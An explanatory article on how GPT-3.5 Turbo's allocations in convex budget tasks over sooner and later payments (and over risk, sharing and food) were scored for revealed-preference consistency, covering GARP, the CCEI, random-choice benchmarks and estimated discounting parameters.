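# Language models given budgets over sooner and later payments, and how consistent their choices are

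## Budget tasks over time and how consistency is scored

In a budget task, a person repeatedly divides a fixed number of points between two goods as the prices of the goods change. Economists use these tasks to test whether one set of preferences can explain all of the person's choices. The goods may be foods, shares in risky assets, or sums of money on two different dates. Choices between dated sums also let economists estimate how heavily the person discounts the future. Since 2023, researchers have given the same tasks to large language models and scored the answers with the methods they use for people.

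Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran the first such experiment, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. In one practice question, the decision maker divides 100 points between today and next month. Each point put on today returns 0.8 dollars in cash today, and each point put on next month returns 0.2 dollars, paid by a check that can be cashed in a month. Putting 90 points on today and 10 on next month, for instance, returns 72 dollars now and 2 dollars later. For the scored questions, the model made 25 allocations, and the researchers drew the two returns at random between 0.1 and 1 dollar per point, with at least one of them at 0.5 or above.

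The price of a dollar in points is the reciprocal of the return per point. If a point returns 0.8 dollars today or 0.2 dollars next month, a dollar today costs 1.25 points and a dollar next month costs 5. The budget line contains every way of dividing the 100 points at those prices, from 80 dollars today and nothing next month to nothing today and 20 dollars next month.

This arithmetic does not depend on dates. Chen and colleagues had models divide the same 100 points between two assets, each equally likely to be the one that pays out, between money for oneself and money for an anonymous stranger, and between kilograms of meat and of tomatoes. Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, treats risk and time within a single framework because the mathematics concerns quantities of goods, and a dollar payable next month is a good like any other. The 25 allocations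 that a model makes in one of these domains form a run, which researchers score as if it came from one human subject.

A budget task with dated payments is called a convex time budget. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) introduced it in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets* to fix a fault in an older method. In that method, people faced a list of either/or choices, such as 16 dollars now or 20 dollars in five weeks, with terms that changed down the list until they switched. To turn the switching point into a discount rate, researchers commonly assumed that utility is linear, so that the twentieth dollar is worth as much as the first. This assumption can make people look more impatient than they are. If someone is indifferent between 16 dollars now and 20 dollars later, linear utility implies that a later dollar is worth 16/20, or 0.80, of a dollar now. But if the person's utility is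 the square root of the amount, the right figure is √16/√20, or about 0.89.

An either/or choice offers only the two ends of a budget line. Andreoni and Sprenger also let people choose points in between, so that researchers can measure a wish to spread payments out separately from impatience. The budgets are called "convex" because the set of options has no gaps. Their 97 students each made 45 allocations of 100 tokens. A token on the later date was usually worth 20 cents and a token on the sooner date between 10 and 20 cents, which implies annual interest rates from zero to over 1,000 percent. The sooner date was the same day, a week away or five weeks away, and the later date was 35, 70 or 98 days after that. Average estimated discount rates were 25 to 35 percent a year, whereas rates above 100 percent had been common in earlier experiments. Andreoni and Sprenger also found no present bias,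 which is extra impatience when the sooner payment is immediate.

Chen and colleagues kept the divisible budget but used a single pair of dates, today and one month later. This simplification doesn't weaken the consistency score, but it considerably limits what the task can show about discounting.

### Two choices that contradict each other

Suppose a subject faces two budget lines, one per round, and spends all 100 points in each round. In one round, a dollar today costs 1 point and a dollar next month costs 2, and the subject chooses bundle A, which is 20 dollars today and 40 next month. In the other round, the prices are reversed, and the subject chooses bundle B, which is 40 dollars today and 20 next month.

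At the prices in the round where the subject chose bundle A, bundle B would have cost 40 × 1 + 20 × 2 = 80 points, so the subject could have bought it with 20 points to spare. At the prices in the round where the subject chose B, A would have cost 20 × 2 + 40 × 1 = 80 points, so the subject could have afforded that too. Nobody who has fixed preferences and prefers more money to less can make both choices. In each round, the subject bought more of the payment on the more expensive date.

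Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. A choice shows that the subject likes the chosen bundle at least as well as anything else within the budget, and better than anything that would have left points over. Let $p_i$ be the prices in round $i$ and $x_i$ the subject's bundle. The choice directly reveals a preference for $x_i$ over $x_j$ if $p_i \cdot x_j \le p_i \cdot x_i$, and a strict preference if the inequality is strict. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out any chain of these direct preferences that returns to its starting bundle through a strict one. The pair A and B is the shortest possible chain of this kind. With only two goods, choices that violate GARP always include a violating pair, so checking pairs of rounds is enough.

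GARP matters because of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. A finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function fits it, meaning a continuous, strictly increasing and concave function that each choice maximizes on its own budget line. The working part of the theorem is a set of inequalities. To fit the choices, one looks for a utility level $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ (the value of one more point) for each round, such that for every pair of rounds

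$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t \, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The search fails for A and B. Bundle B costs 20 points less than A at A's prices, so the inequality gives $u_B \le u_A - 20\lambda_A$. Bundle A likewise costs 20 points less than B at B's prices, so $u_A \le u_B - 20\lambda_B$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \le -20(\lambda_A + \lambda_B)$, which is impossible because $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ must be positive.

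According to Echenique's survey, if choices fit any utility function under which a slightly better bundle always lies nearby, they also fit a concave one, so budget data of this kind can never refute concavity. Many different functions can also explain the same 25 allocations, so passing the test shows that some utility function fits the choices without identifying a unique one.

### From pass or fail to a score

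GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a set of choices with one trivial violation fails just as one with many serious violations does. Researchers therefore usually also report Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), a score from 0 to 1. They multiply every budget by a common factor $e$ when making comparisons, so that a choice reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than $e$ times the budget. Lowering $e$ removes comparisons, and the CCEI is the largest $e$ at which the remaining ones contain no contradiction (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, each bundle costs 80 of the 100 points at the other's prices. When $e$ is 0.81, each bundle still costs less than the shrunken budget at those prices, so the choices contradict each other. When $e$ is 0.80, neither bundle is strictly cheaper than the shrunken budget, so the contradiction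 disappears and the CCEI is 0.80.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects to reading a critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) of 0.8 as 20 percent of the money wasted. He argues that waste presupposes a goal the subject could have reached with less money, and that this goal cannot be utility, since no utility function fits the choices. The reading persists, though sometimes in a more careful form. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes a subject as leaving "up to" one minus the CCEI of each budget on the table.

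Echenique also gives a numerical example with two bundles. With budgets scaled to 100 points, one bundle would have cost 80 points at the other's prices, and the other only 50. The CCEI is again 0.80, because removing one comparison is enough to remove the contradiction, and the 80-point comparison is removed first. Yet buying each bundle at the other round's prices would have cost 130 points in total instead of 200, a saving of 35 percent. In the symmetrical case of A and B, the same swap saves 20 percent, which may be why the loose reading seems natural.

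Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index with a more exact interpretation. If a subject's CCEI is 0.80, then whatever well-behaved utility function we assume the subject has, there is at least one round in which the subject could have reached the same utility with a budget almost 20 percent smaller. For some such function, no round allows a materially larger saving. This interpretation is sound but weaker than it first appears, because it bounds the saving in the worst round without showing how much could have been saved in each of the other 24.

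This problem affects comparisons between subjects most. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who share the same pair of conflicting preferences. Alice follows one of them in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates, yet both have a CCEI of 0.80. Similarly, one odd answer among 25 allocations can lower the CCEI as much as a dozen would, so a low score can come from one serious mistake or from widespread inconsistency.

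Other indices pick up what the CCEI leaves out, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, set three of them beside it:

- The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of the choices that satisfies GARP: 0.5 for the pair A and B, 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob.
- The money pump index is the share of spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the contradictions, on average: 40 points out of 200, or 0.20, for A and B.
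- The minimum cost index is the cheapest set of comparisons whose removal breaks every contradiction, as a share of total spending: one comparison worth 20 points out of 200, or 0.10, for A and B.

Another limitation of the CCEI is that it can equal 1 even when choices violate GARP, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, which proposes the index as a possible training signal for language models. This requires an exact tie between the budget and the cost of a bundle the subject did not choose. Suppose a dollar today costs 1 point and a dollar later costs 3, and the subject takes 10 dollars today and 30 later. The prices are then reversed, and the subject takes 25 and 25. At the first prices, the 25/25 bundle costs 25 + 75 = 100 points, which is exactly the budget, so the first choice reveals a weak preference for 10/30. At the second prices, the 10/30 bundle costs only 60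 points, so the second choice reveals a strict preference for 25/25, which violates GARP. Shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, breaks the tie and removes the violation. The CCEI is the upper limit of the budget fractions at which the choices pass GARP, so it still equals 1.

Andrews proves that the discrepancy has probability zero when prices are drawn independently in each round from continuous distributions and income is either fixed or independent of the prices. Each choice must also use up the whole budget and depend only on that round's prices and income. Language-model experiments may not meet these conditions. In their 2023 study, Chen and colleagues rounded the returns to two decimals, so ties were possible, and sent the 25 questions in an unbroken sequence, so an answer could depend on earlier questions. Ties on that grid should still be rare, and a researcher can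 remove the doubt by checking GARP directly and reporting the result next to the index.

### The random-choice benchmark

How good a score of 0.80 or 0.99 is depends on the budget lines. Two lines that do not cross cannot produce a contradiction, because any bundle on the higher line is unaffordable on the lower one. If all 25 lines were nested, every subject would score 1, including one who chose at random.

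Even budget lines that cross may detect little inconsistency. The two lines in the worked violation cross where the subject gets 33.3 dollars on each date. A contradiction requires each choice to fall on the part of its line that lies inside the other budget, which is a third of the line. A subject who picks a random point on each line does this with probability one in nine, so eight out of nine random subjects would get a perfect score.

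In 1987, Bronars proposed a random-choice benchmark for these scores. The researcher simulates many subjects who each pick a uniformly random point on every budget line, then measures how often they violate GARP and how low they score. Twenty-five rounds make 300 pairs of lines, many of which cross, so a random subject has many chances to violate GARP. On the lines that Chen and colleagues used for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 99.9 percent of the simulated subjects did so. Without that figure, the model's average scores of 0.997 or more in all four domains would be weak evidence of consistency.

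The benchmark is a low bar because it only rules out haphazard choice over the whole budget line. Andrews adds that, even apart from this benchmark, tests with two goods and a modest number of budgets may have limited power to detect inconsistency. Richer tests, Andrews notes, are easy to run on a language model, which can answer far more questions than a human volunteer would.

### Four mechanical rules with perfect scores

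Some very simple procedures pass GARP on any set of budget lines. One puts all the points on the date when a point returns more. This is a corner allocation, which spends the whole budget on a single date or good. Another puts half the points on each date, whatever the returns. A third divides the points so that both dates get the same number of dollars. A fourth, the proportional split, divides the points in proportion to each date's return per point.

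Each rule passes because it maximizes a textbook utility function. Chen and colleagues describe preferences over dated payments with two parameters:

$$U = \alpha\, u(x_{\text{today}}) + (1-\alpha)\, u(x_{\text{later}}), \qquad u(z) = z^{\rho}/\rho,$$

with $u(z) = \ln z$ when $\rho = 0$. The weight on today, $\alpha$, equals 0.5 when today's and next month's dollars count equally. The curvature, $\rho$, equals 1 when the subject puts everything on the cheaper date, and lower values mean a stronger wish to spread payments out.

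Let $\alpha$ be 0.5, let a point return $M$ dollars today and $N$ dollars later, and let $a$ be the points on today. At the best division, the last point on each date adds the same utility, so $M(aM)^{\rho-1} = N((100-a)N)^{\rho-1}$. Rearranged, this is

$$\frac{a}{100-a} = \left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{\rho/(1-\rho)}.$$

This formula produces all four rules. When $\rho$ is 0, the exponent is 0 and the points are split evenly, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. When $\rho$ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the points are split in proportion to the returns. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and all the points go to the date with the higher return, which is the case of linear utility. As $\rho$ falls toward minus infinity, the exponent approaches −1, so the points are split in inverse proportion to the returns and both dates receive equal dollars. This is Leontief utility,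 under which extra money on one date is worthless without extra money on the other.

For the practice question, with returns of 0.8 dollars today and 0.2 dollars later, the rules give these allocations:

| Rule | Utility function ($\alpha$ = 0.5) | Points today / later | Dollars today / later | Total dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the cheaper date | Linear ($\rho$ = 1) | 100 / 0 | 80 / 0 | 80 |
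| Half the points on each date | Cobb-Douglas ($\rho$ = 0) | 50 / 50 | 40 / 10 | 50 |
| Equal dollars on each date | Leontief ($\rho$ → −∞) | 20 / 80 | 16 / 16 | 32 |
| Proportional split | $\rho$ = 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 64 / 4 | 68 |

The totals range from 32 to 80 dollars, and all four rules have a CCEI of 1. A person with a bank account would have good reason to prefer the 80 dollars, since they could save part of it to reproduce any of the other three bundles and have money left over. GARP does not test for this, because it treats the two dated payments as the goods, and any stable preference over them satisfies it.

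A subject can score 1 on consistency without reading the returns, for example by answering "50 and 50" to every question or by putting all the points on today every time. To catch such subjects, Chen and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities, which should be strongly negative if the subject buys less of a payment as it gets more expensive. This detects the equal-dollars rule, where the ratio of quantities never changes, but misses the fixed 50/50 split. Half the points buy fewer dollars when dollars cost more, so the correlation is −1 even though the subject always gives the same answer.

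People also use such rules. In Andreoni and Sprenger's experiment, about 70 percent of allocations were at either end of the budget line. A language model therefore shouldn't be rated below people just because a simple rule produced its perfect score. But the score alone cannot show whether the choices reflect a considered attitude to time or simple arithmetic.

### Three meanings of consistency

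In ordinary speech, being consistent about money and time can mean making choices that fit together, discounting the future at a steady rate, or sticking to a savings plan. Economists test these separately, and GARP tests only the first.

Discounting at a constant rate, so that each further month of delay reduces the value of a dollar by the same proportion, is a stricter requirement. The standard model also applies the same utility function to money on every date. Choices can satisfy GARP and still fit no such model. Suppose that in one round a point returns 0.2 dollars today or 0.5 later, and the subject puts 80 points on today and 20 on later, for 16 dollars now and 10 later. In another round a point returns 0.8 dollars today or 1 dollar later, and the subject puts 40 points on today and 60 on later, for 32 dollars now and 60 later. These choices satisfy GARP because the first budget line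 lies wholly inside the second. But if the utility function is concave and the same on both dates, taking more money today than later in the first round makes sense only if a later dollar is worth at most 0.4 of a dollar today, and taking more money later in the second makes sense only if it is worth at least 0.8, so no single discount factor fits both choices.

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2017), in *Testable Implications of Quasi-Hyperbolic and Exponential Time Discounting*, derived exact GARP-style tests for constant-rate discounting and applied them to Andreoni and Sprenger's data. Fewer than half of the subjects passed. Only a few more passed when the tests allowed for present bias, modeled as an extra penalty on all payments that are not immediate.

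Testing whether people keep to a plan takes a second session. Someone may say in January that they prefer 110 dollars in five weeks to 100 dollars in four, then take the 100 when the four weeks have passed. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested this with first-year students in Vancouver, who chose between payments a week apart and faced the same pair of dates again four weeks later, when the sooner payment had become immediate. Halevy distinguishes stationarity (the ranking of two payments depends only on the amounts and the gap between the dates), time invariance (preferences do not change with the calendar) and time consistency (the ranking stays the same when the date arrives). Any two of these imply the third. More than half of the students kept to their earlier choices, and only three-quarters of those who did had stationary preferences. Of the students who changed their minds,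 about half had stationary preferences at the first session, meaning they required the same extra money to wait a week whether the sooner payment was immediate or four weeks away. These students had shown no present bias when they made the plan, and their preferences had changed by the second session.

Gauthier (2025), in *Exponential Discounting under Partial Efficiency*, measures the gap in grocery purchases. The method splits a household's departure from constant-rate discounting into two factors, the CCEI and a second index, which Gauthier calls time consistency, for the discounting model's requirements beyond GARP. Over two years of purchases by 494 American households, the CCEI averaged 0.955 and the second index 0.837, so households that look close to consistent by the first measure are considerably less so by the second.

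The time task that Chen and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 Turbo provides little evidence about consistency in either of the stricter senses. Andreoni and Sprenger varied the delay to measure discounting and the starting date to detect present bias. Chen and colleagues used only two dates, today and one month later, so any weight on the later payment fits some constant discount rate, and there is no second delay to compare it with. Every question is also asked from the standpoint of today, so the task never tests whether the model would keep to an earlier plan.

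## The 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo

Chen and colleagues ran their experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which came out in March 2023 and powered ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI has since withdrawn the model. Its list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last remaining versions, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a public tracker, lists the shutdown as complete. OpenAI's newest general-purpose models in late November 2026 were GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The scores below therefore don't show what a current model would do.

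### The messages sent to the model

Chen and colleagues used the model through OpenAI's programming interface instead of the ChatGPT website, because the interface let them fix the settings and repeat the task thousands of times. A request to this interface is a list of messages, each labeled "system" for general instructions, "assistant" for the model's turns, or "user" for the turns of the person talking to it. The researchers wrote all three kinds.

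In the system message, the researchers told the model to act as a "human decision maker" who would face 25 rounds and should look for the "solutions that you like most". They also told it to answer in every round and warned that they would treat a missing answer as a random choice. They required answers because the model might otherwise reply that an AI language model cannot make decisions. The model sometimes refused to answer anyway, and the researchers left those cases out of the analysis.

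The assistant message contained the rules of the task, including the 100 points per round, what the points would buy, and the answer format, which was the number of points for the first good followed by the number for the second. Assistant messages normally contain text the model has already written, so GPT-3.5 Turbo received the rules as if it had stated them earlier. The researchers put the rules there to help the model keep track of the details.

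Before the scored rounds, the researchers asked the model three test questions in each domain, 25 times each, and found no misunderstandings. For the time task, one question was how much 90 points on today and 10 on next month would return at 0.8 and 0.2 dollars per point, and another was when the 2 dollars would be available. The sample replies get both right. The reply about returns also adds the two payments to get 74 dollars, as if a dollar next month were the same as a dollar today.

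In the remaining time question, the model had to allocate points at those returns and give a reason, so there was no correct answer. In the sample reply, the model put 75 points on today and 25 on next month, which returned 60 dollars now and 5 later, and called this "a good balance between immediate and future returns".

Some of the other sample replies contain mistakes. In the food version, a point bought 0.8 kilograms of meat or 0.2 kilograms of tomatoes, and the model gave 70 points to meat partly because meat "is more expensive". Meat usually is more expensive in a supermarket, but in this question a kilogram of it cost a quarter as much as a kilogram of tomatoes. A September 2023 draft of the paper also includes a reply from the social version with an arithmetic error. The model calculated that 60 points for oneself at 0.8 dollars each and 40 for the other person at 0.2 dollars each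 came to 60 and 40 dollars, when the correct amounts are 48 and 8. The error was partly due to the question, which referred to two assets instead of two people, and the researchers later reworded it. Still, the test questions mainly showed that the model could work out what a given allocation pays. They are weak evidence that it used this arithmetic when it chose an allocation.

For the scored rounds, the researchers put 25 allocation questions into the user's message, one after another, to make the results easier to replicate and to reduce variation in the replies. The returns ranged from 0.1 to 1, so one good could be up to ten times as expensive as the other. At least one of the two returns had to be 0.5 or more, which meant that every budget could buy at least 50 units of one good. This minimum excludes very small budgets, which would lie inside nearly all the others and so could rarely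 reveal a contradiction between choices.

The researchers collected 100 runs in each of the four domains, for a total of 10,000 allocations. They set the model's temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next word, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one.

### The time task and the three other versions

In the time task, the sooner payment is cash and the later one is a check. A subject who finds checks a nuisance would favor the payment today even if they didn't mind waiting, and the task cannot distinguish this preference from impatience. The money was also imaginary, so the model could not spend it today and did not have to wait a month for it.

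In the risk version, a decision maker who puts 90 points on asset A and 10 on asset B at the practice returns has an equal chance of getting 72 dollars or 2 dollars. A subject who cares only about the average payoff puts everything on the asset with the higher return, while a cautious one accepts a lower average to bring the two outcomes closer together.

In the social version, the instructions specified a new stranger in every round and no feedback between rounds, which removed any reason to reward or punish someone for an earlier round. The food version involved no delay, chance or second person. Its quantities were unusually large for a shopping trip, since 100 points could buy up to 100 kilograms of meat or tomatoes.

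The model had to "invest" points in the time and risk versions, "allocate" them in the social version and "spend" them in the food version. The scores were so similar in all four domains that the choice of verb probably made little difference to consistency, though the word "invest" could conceivably encourage a subject to look for high returns.

### Baseline scores

| Domain | Goods on the budget line | Runs with no GARP violation, out of 100 | Mean CCEI | Mean rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity |
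|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Cash today and a check in one month | 89 | 0.997 | −0.966 |
| Risk | Dollars from either of two equally likely assets | 95 | 0.998 | −0.984 |
| Social | Dollars for oneself and for a stranger | 81 | 0.997 | −0.951 |
| Food | Kilograms of meat and of tomatoes | 92 | 0.999 | −0.992 |

Most runs fit some utility function exactly, and the rest came close. A run that passes GARP has a CCEI of 1, so the 11 runs that failed in the time domain account for the whole gap between the average of 0.997 and a perfect score. That gap totals about 0.3 over 100 runs, or a little under 0.03 per failing run, so the failing runs averaged about 0.97. The same calculation gives an average of about 0.98 for the 19 failing runs in the social domain. The model's choices were inconsistent more often when it divided money with a stranger than when it divided money between dates, but the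 inconsistencies were, if anything, smaller.

With 100 runs in each domain, luck in the draw of prices could easily explain the gap between 89 passing runs for time and 95 for risk. It is much less likely to explain the gap between 95 for risk and 81 for social choices.

### How much inconsistency the budgets could detect

Only about one in a thousand simulated random choosers satisfied GARP on these budgets. Chen and colleagues subtracted this share from the model's pass rate to get a measure called predictive success, which was 0.890 − 0.001 = 0.889 for the time task. The measure is 1 if every subject passes and no random chooser does, and 0 if subjects pass no more often than random choosers. It was 0.949 for risk, 0.809 for social choices and 0.919 for food.

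A pass rate doesn't show how badly the random choosers fail. For that, the researchers computed a Selten score, which applies the same subtraction to the CCEI. They took the 25 budget lines that a run had faced, simulated random choosers on those lines, and subtracted the average CCEI of the random choosers from the run's own. The mean Selten score for the time task was 0.274. Since the model's mean CCEI was 0.997, the mean for random choosers must have been

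$$0.997 - 0.274 = 0.723.$$

The Selten scores were 0.279 for risk, 0.275 for social choices and 0.281 for food. A subject who picks points at random on budgets like these gets a CCEI of about 0.72 on average (0.719 for risk, 0.722 for social choices and 0.718 for food).

The CCEI formally runs from 0 to 1, but random choice in this task scores about 0.72, so nearly all of the informative range lies between 0.72 and 1. A score of 0.86 is halfway between random choice and perfect consistency, and a score of 0.80 is less than a third of the way. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in the time task was about 99 percent of the way.

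As a further check, Chen and colleagues built 10,000 synthetic subjects, each from 25 choices drawn at random from those the real subjects had made. This bootstrap test uses actual choices instead of an artificial benchmark in which every point on a budget line is equally likely. The premise is that if the budgets can detect inconsistency, a mix of different subjects' choices should usually violate GARP. Only 26.3 percent of the synthetic subjects built from GPT's time choices violated it, compared with 96.6 percent of those built from people's choices in a parallel experiment.

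The test works only if the subjects differ from one another. Suppose one person always takes everything today and another always takes everything next month. Each is perfectly consistent, but a choice from one combined with a choice from the other may not be. In a round where a point returns 0.5 dollars today or 0.8 next month, the first person gets 50 dollars today. In a round where the returns are swapped, the second person gets 50 dollars next month. However, 50 dollars next month would have taken only 62.5 points in the first round, and 50 dollars today would have taken only 62.5 in the second. The two choices together therefore violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.625.

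If everyone followed the same rule, a set of choices combined from different people would follow it too, and would pass the consistency test. The low figure for GPT therefore reflects how similar its runs were. The budgets could still detect inconsistency, since random choosers almost always failed. The preference parameters that the researchers estimated for each run were also tightly clustered. In a later summary of the work, Chen and colleagues describe "highly similar patterns across multiple repetitions".

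How alike the runs were becomes clearer when the patchworks are set against the real runs:

| Domain | Real runs that violated GARP | Patchworks of different runs that violated GARP |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11% | 26.3% |
| Risk | 5% | 7.9% |
| Social | 19% | 26.0% |
| Food | 8% | 8.5% |

Because the model received all 25 questions in an unbroken sequence, it could have settled on a rule in its first few answers and then copied it. Each run would then look consistent even if no stable rule held across runs. If copying were the main source of the high scores, patchworks of 25 allocations taken from many separate runs should have failed far more often than real runs. For food, the patchworks were about as consistent as real runs. In the time task, they failed more than twice as often, which copying may partly explain, but almost three-quarters of them still passed.

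### How the allocations responded to prices

The rank correlations in the table of baseline scores measure how closely the model's allocations followed prices. For each run in the time task, the researchers ranked the 25 rounds by the price of a dollar today relative to a dollar next month, and again by the number of dollars the model took today relative to the number it took next month. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which uses only the order of the rounds and equals −1 if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

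The time average of −0.966 is close to that limit. At that correlation, a typical round is about two places, out of 25, from where an exact reversal would put it. At the food average of −0.992, it is about one place away. Social choices were again the least orderly, at −0.951, while risk choices averaged −0.984, between time and food. Fewer than 3 percent of the model's baseline allocations were corner allocations, which put everything on one good.

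With only two goods, every GARP violation involves a pair of rounds in which the subject takes relatively more of a payment in the round where it is relatively more expensive, as with bundles A and B earlier. A run with a correlation of exactly −1 contains no such pair, so it must pass GARP. Imperfect runs often pass too, because a pair in the wrong order doesn't violate GARP if one budget line lies inside the other, or if the lines cross somewhere other than between the two chosen bundles. The time runs could therefore have an average correlation of −0.966 while 89 of them had no violations.

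Rounding cannot explain the runs that failed, even though the allocations in the sample replies are round numbers such as 75 and 25. A subject who follows a proportional split and rounds to the nearest five or ten points never puts fewer points on today when today's relative return improves. Each of the 11 failing time runs must contain at least one pair of rounds in which the model put fewer points on today in the round where today's return was relatively better.

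GPT-3.5 Turbo probably did not use a fixed 50/50 split, although that would also produce a correlation of −1. The curvature estimated from the same allocations is close to 0.5, the value for a proportional split, and well away from 0, the value for a fixed split.

### One model measured a hundred times

The researchers treat the 100 runs as 100 subjects in their statistical tests. This is reasonable in one respect, because the returns varied between runs. The average therefore shows how the model handles this kind of question in general and does not depend on one lucky list of prices. The remaining uncertainty is modest. A model that passes in 89 of 100 runs could plausibly have a long-run pass rate anywhere from about 81 to 94 percent.

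But all the runs come from the same model, with the same instructions, at a setting where Chen and colleagues describe its answers as deterministic. The variation between runs should therefore come from the price lists, whereas variation in a sample of 100 people also comes from their different tastes and habits. More runs would give a more precise estimate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's average, but they would not show how much language models differ from one another, or whether the same model would keep its score under other instructions.

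The researchers repeated the experiment at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, which make the replies more random. The consistency scores did not change significantly. This comparison covers only valid replies, and 4.7 percent of replies were invalid at 0.5 and 9.8 percent at 1. The result is evidence that the high scores did not depend on always choosing the most probable word, although the added variation still came from a single model.

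The name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" covers more than one system. OpenAI's list includes four chat versions, with shutdown dates of September 2024 for 0301 and 0613, September 2026 for 1106, and October 2026 for 0125. The company announced one round of updates in June 2023, the month before the parallel experiment with people. Results from one version may not hold for the next, and researchers can no longer check this by running the task through OpenAI's public interface because all four versions have been shut down.

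## Discounting and curvature implied by the allocations

Since most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's runs fit some utility function, researchers can estimate one and see how much it discounts the later payment. Chen and colleagues did this for the time task with the two-parameter function described earlier,

$$U = \alpha\, u(x_1) + (1-\alpha)\, u(x_2), \qquad u(z) = z^{\rho}/\rho,$$

where $x_1$ is the number of dollars received today and $x_2$ the number received next month. They left out any run with a CCEI below 0.95, since preference estimates mean little when no utility function comes close to fitting the choices. With an average score of 0.997, this rule can have removed at most six of the 100 time runs.

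### From parameters to points

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the prices, in points, of a dollar today and a dollar next month. As before, the last point on each date adds the same utility at the best division. A point on today buys $1/p_1$ dollars, and each extra dollar adds $\alpha x_1^{\rho-1}$, so

$$\frac{\alpha\, x_1^{\rho-1}}{p_1} = \frac{(1-\alpha)\, x_2^{\rho-1}}{p_2}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the demand condition:

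$$\ln\frac{x_1}{x_2} = -\frac{1}{1-\rho}\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} + \ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\right].$$

This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Its slope depends only on the curvature $\rho$ and measures how strongly the subject responds to prices. For a given slope, changing the weight on today, $\alpha$, moves the whole line up or down.

The logarithm has no value at a corner allocation, where one payment is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore estimated the parameters from the share of the budget spent on today, which follows from the same condition:

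$$\frac{p_1 x_1}{100} = \frac{g}{(p_1/p_2)^{r} + g}, \qquad r = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}, \qquad g = \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\rho)}.$$

The left side is the fraction of the 100 points that the subject allocates to today. The researchers estimated $g$ and $r$ with a tobit model, a regression that allows for many shares being exactly 0 or 1, and converted the results back into $\alpha$ and $\rho$.

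When both dates offer the same return, the price ratio is 1 and the share of points on today is $g/(1+g)$. More than half the points go to today if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, and to next month if it is below 0.5. The curvature determines how the split changes when the returns differ, as in the four mechanical rules.

### The implied discount rate

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the pooled estimates were $\alpha = 0.504$ and $\rho = 0.466$, each with a standard error of 0.003. In terms of points, with $a$ points on today and returns per point of $M$ dollars today and $N$ dollars next month, these estimates amount to

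$$\frac{a}{100-a} \approx 1.03 \left(\frac{M}{N}\right)^{0.87}.$$

The value of a dollar next month relative to a dollar today is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, or

$$\frac{0.496}{0.504} \approx 0.984.$$

This monthly discount factor corresponds to a discount rate of about 1.6 percent a month, which compounds to about 21 percent a year.

The estimated annual discount rate of 21 percent is far too imprecise to show that the model discounts like a moderately impatient person. The 95 percent confidence interval for $\alpha$ runs from about 0.498 to 0.510, which corresponds to annual discount rates from about −9 percent to 61 percent. The interval includes 0.5, which means no discounting, and lower values, at which the later dollar is worth more. When Chen and colleagues estimated the parameters separately for each run, the average $\alpha$ was again 0.504, with a standard error of about 0.002, which puts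 0.5 right at the edge of the interval. Both calculations provide only weak evidence that the model discounted the later payment.

The annual rate is so imprecise because compounding magnifies tiny differences in $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ reported as 0.504 could lie anywhere between 0.5035 and 0.5045, and the ends of that range imply annual rates of 18 and 24 percent. The standard deviation of $\alpha$ across runs was 0.020, so a run one standard deviation above the average implies an annual discount rate of more than 200 percent, while one standard deviation below implies about −54 percent.

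When both dates offer the same return, the fitted formula puts 50.7 of the 100 points on today, so the estimated discount rate of 21 percent corresponds to only 0.7 points more than an even split. With the same curvature, a rate of 5 percent a year would put 50.2 points on today, and a rate of 100 percent would put only 52.7. If a model tends to answer in round numbers, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in the sample replies, only an average over many rounds could distinguish any of these rates from zero.

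In a later summary, Chen and colleagues describe the model as showing "greater patience" than people. A perfectly patient subject would produce an $\alpha$ near 0.5, but so would a subject who ignored the dates, and the time estimates alone cannot distinguish the two.

### The same parameters in four domains

The other three versions of the task help here because they don't involve waiting. For money shared with a stranger and for food, Chen and colleagues used $[\alpha x_1^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)x_2^{\rho}]^{1/\rho}$, which looks slightly different but ranks bundles in the same order and gives the same share formula. In the risk version, $\alpha$ is the weight on whichever outcome is better, so 0.5 means the subject weights the two equally likely outcomes equally.

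| Domain | $\alpha$ is the weight on | $\alpha$ (standard error) | $\rho$ (standard error) | Points on the good returning 0.8 when the other returns 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Money today | 0.504 (0.003) | 0.466 (0.003) | 78 |
| Risk | The better outcome | 0.508 (0.003) | 0.488 (0.003) | 80 |
| Social | Money for oneself | 0.512 (0.004) | 0.520 (0.004) | 83 |
| Food | Meat | 0.501 (0.002) | 0.491 (0.002) | 79 |

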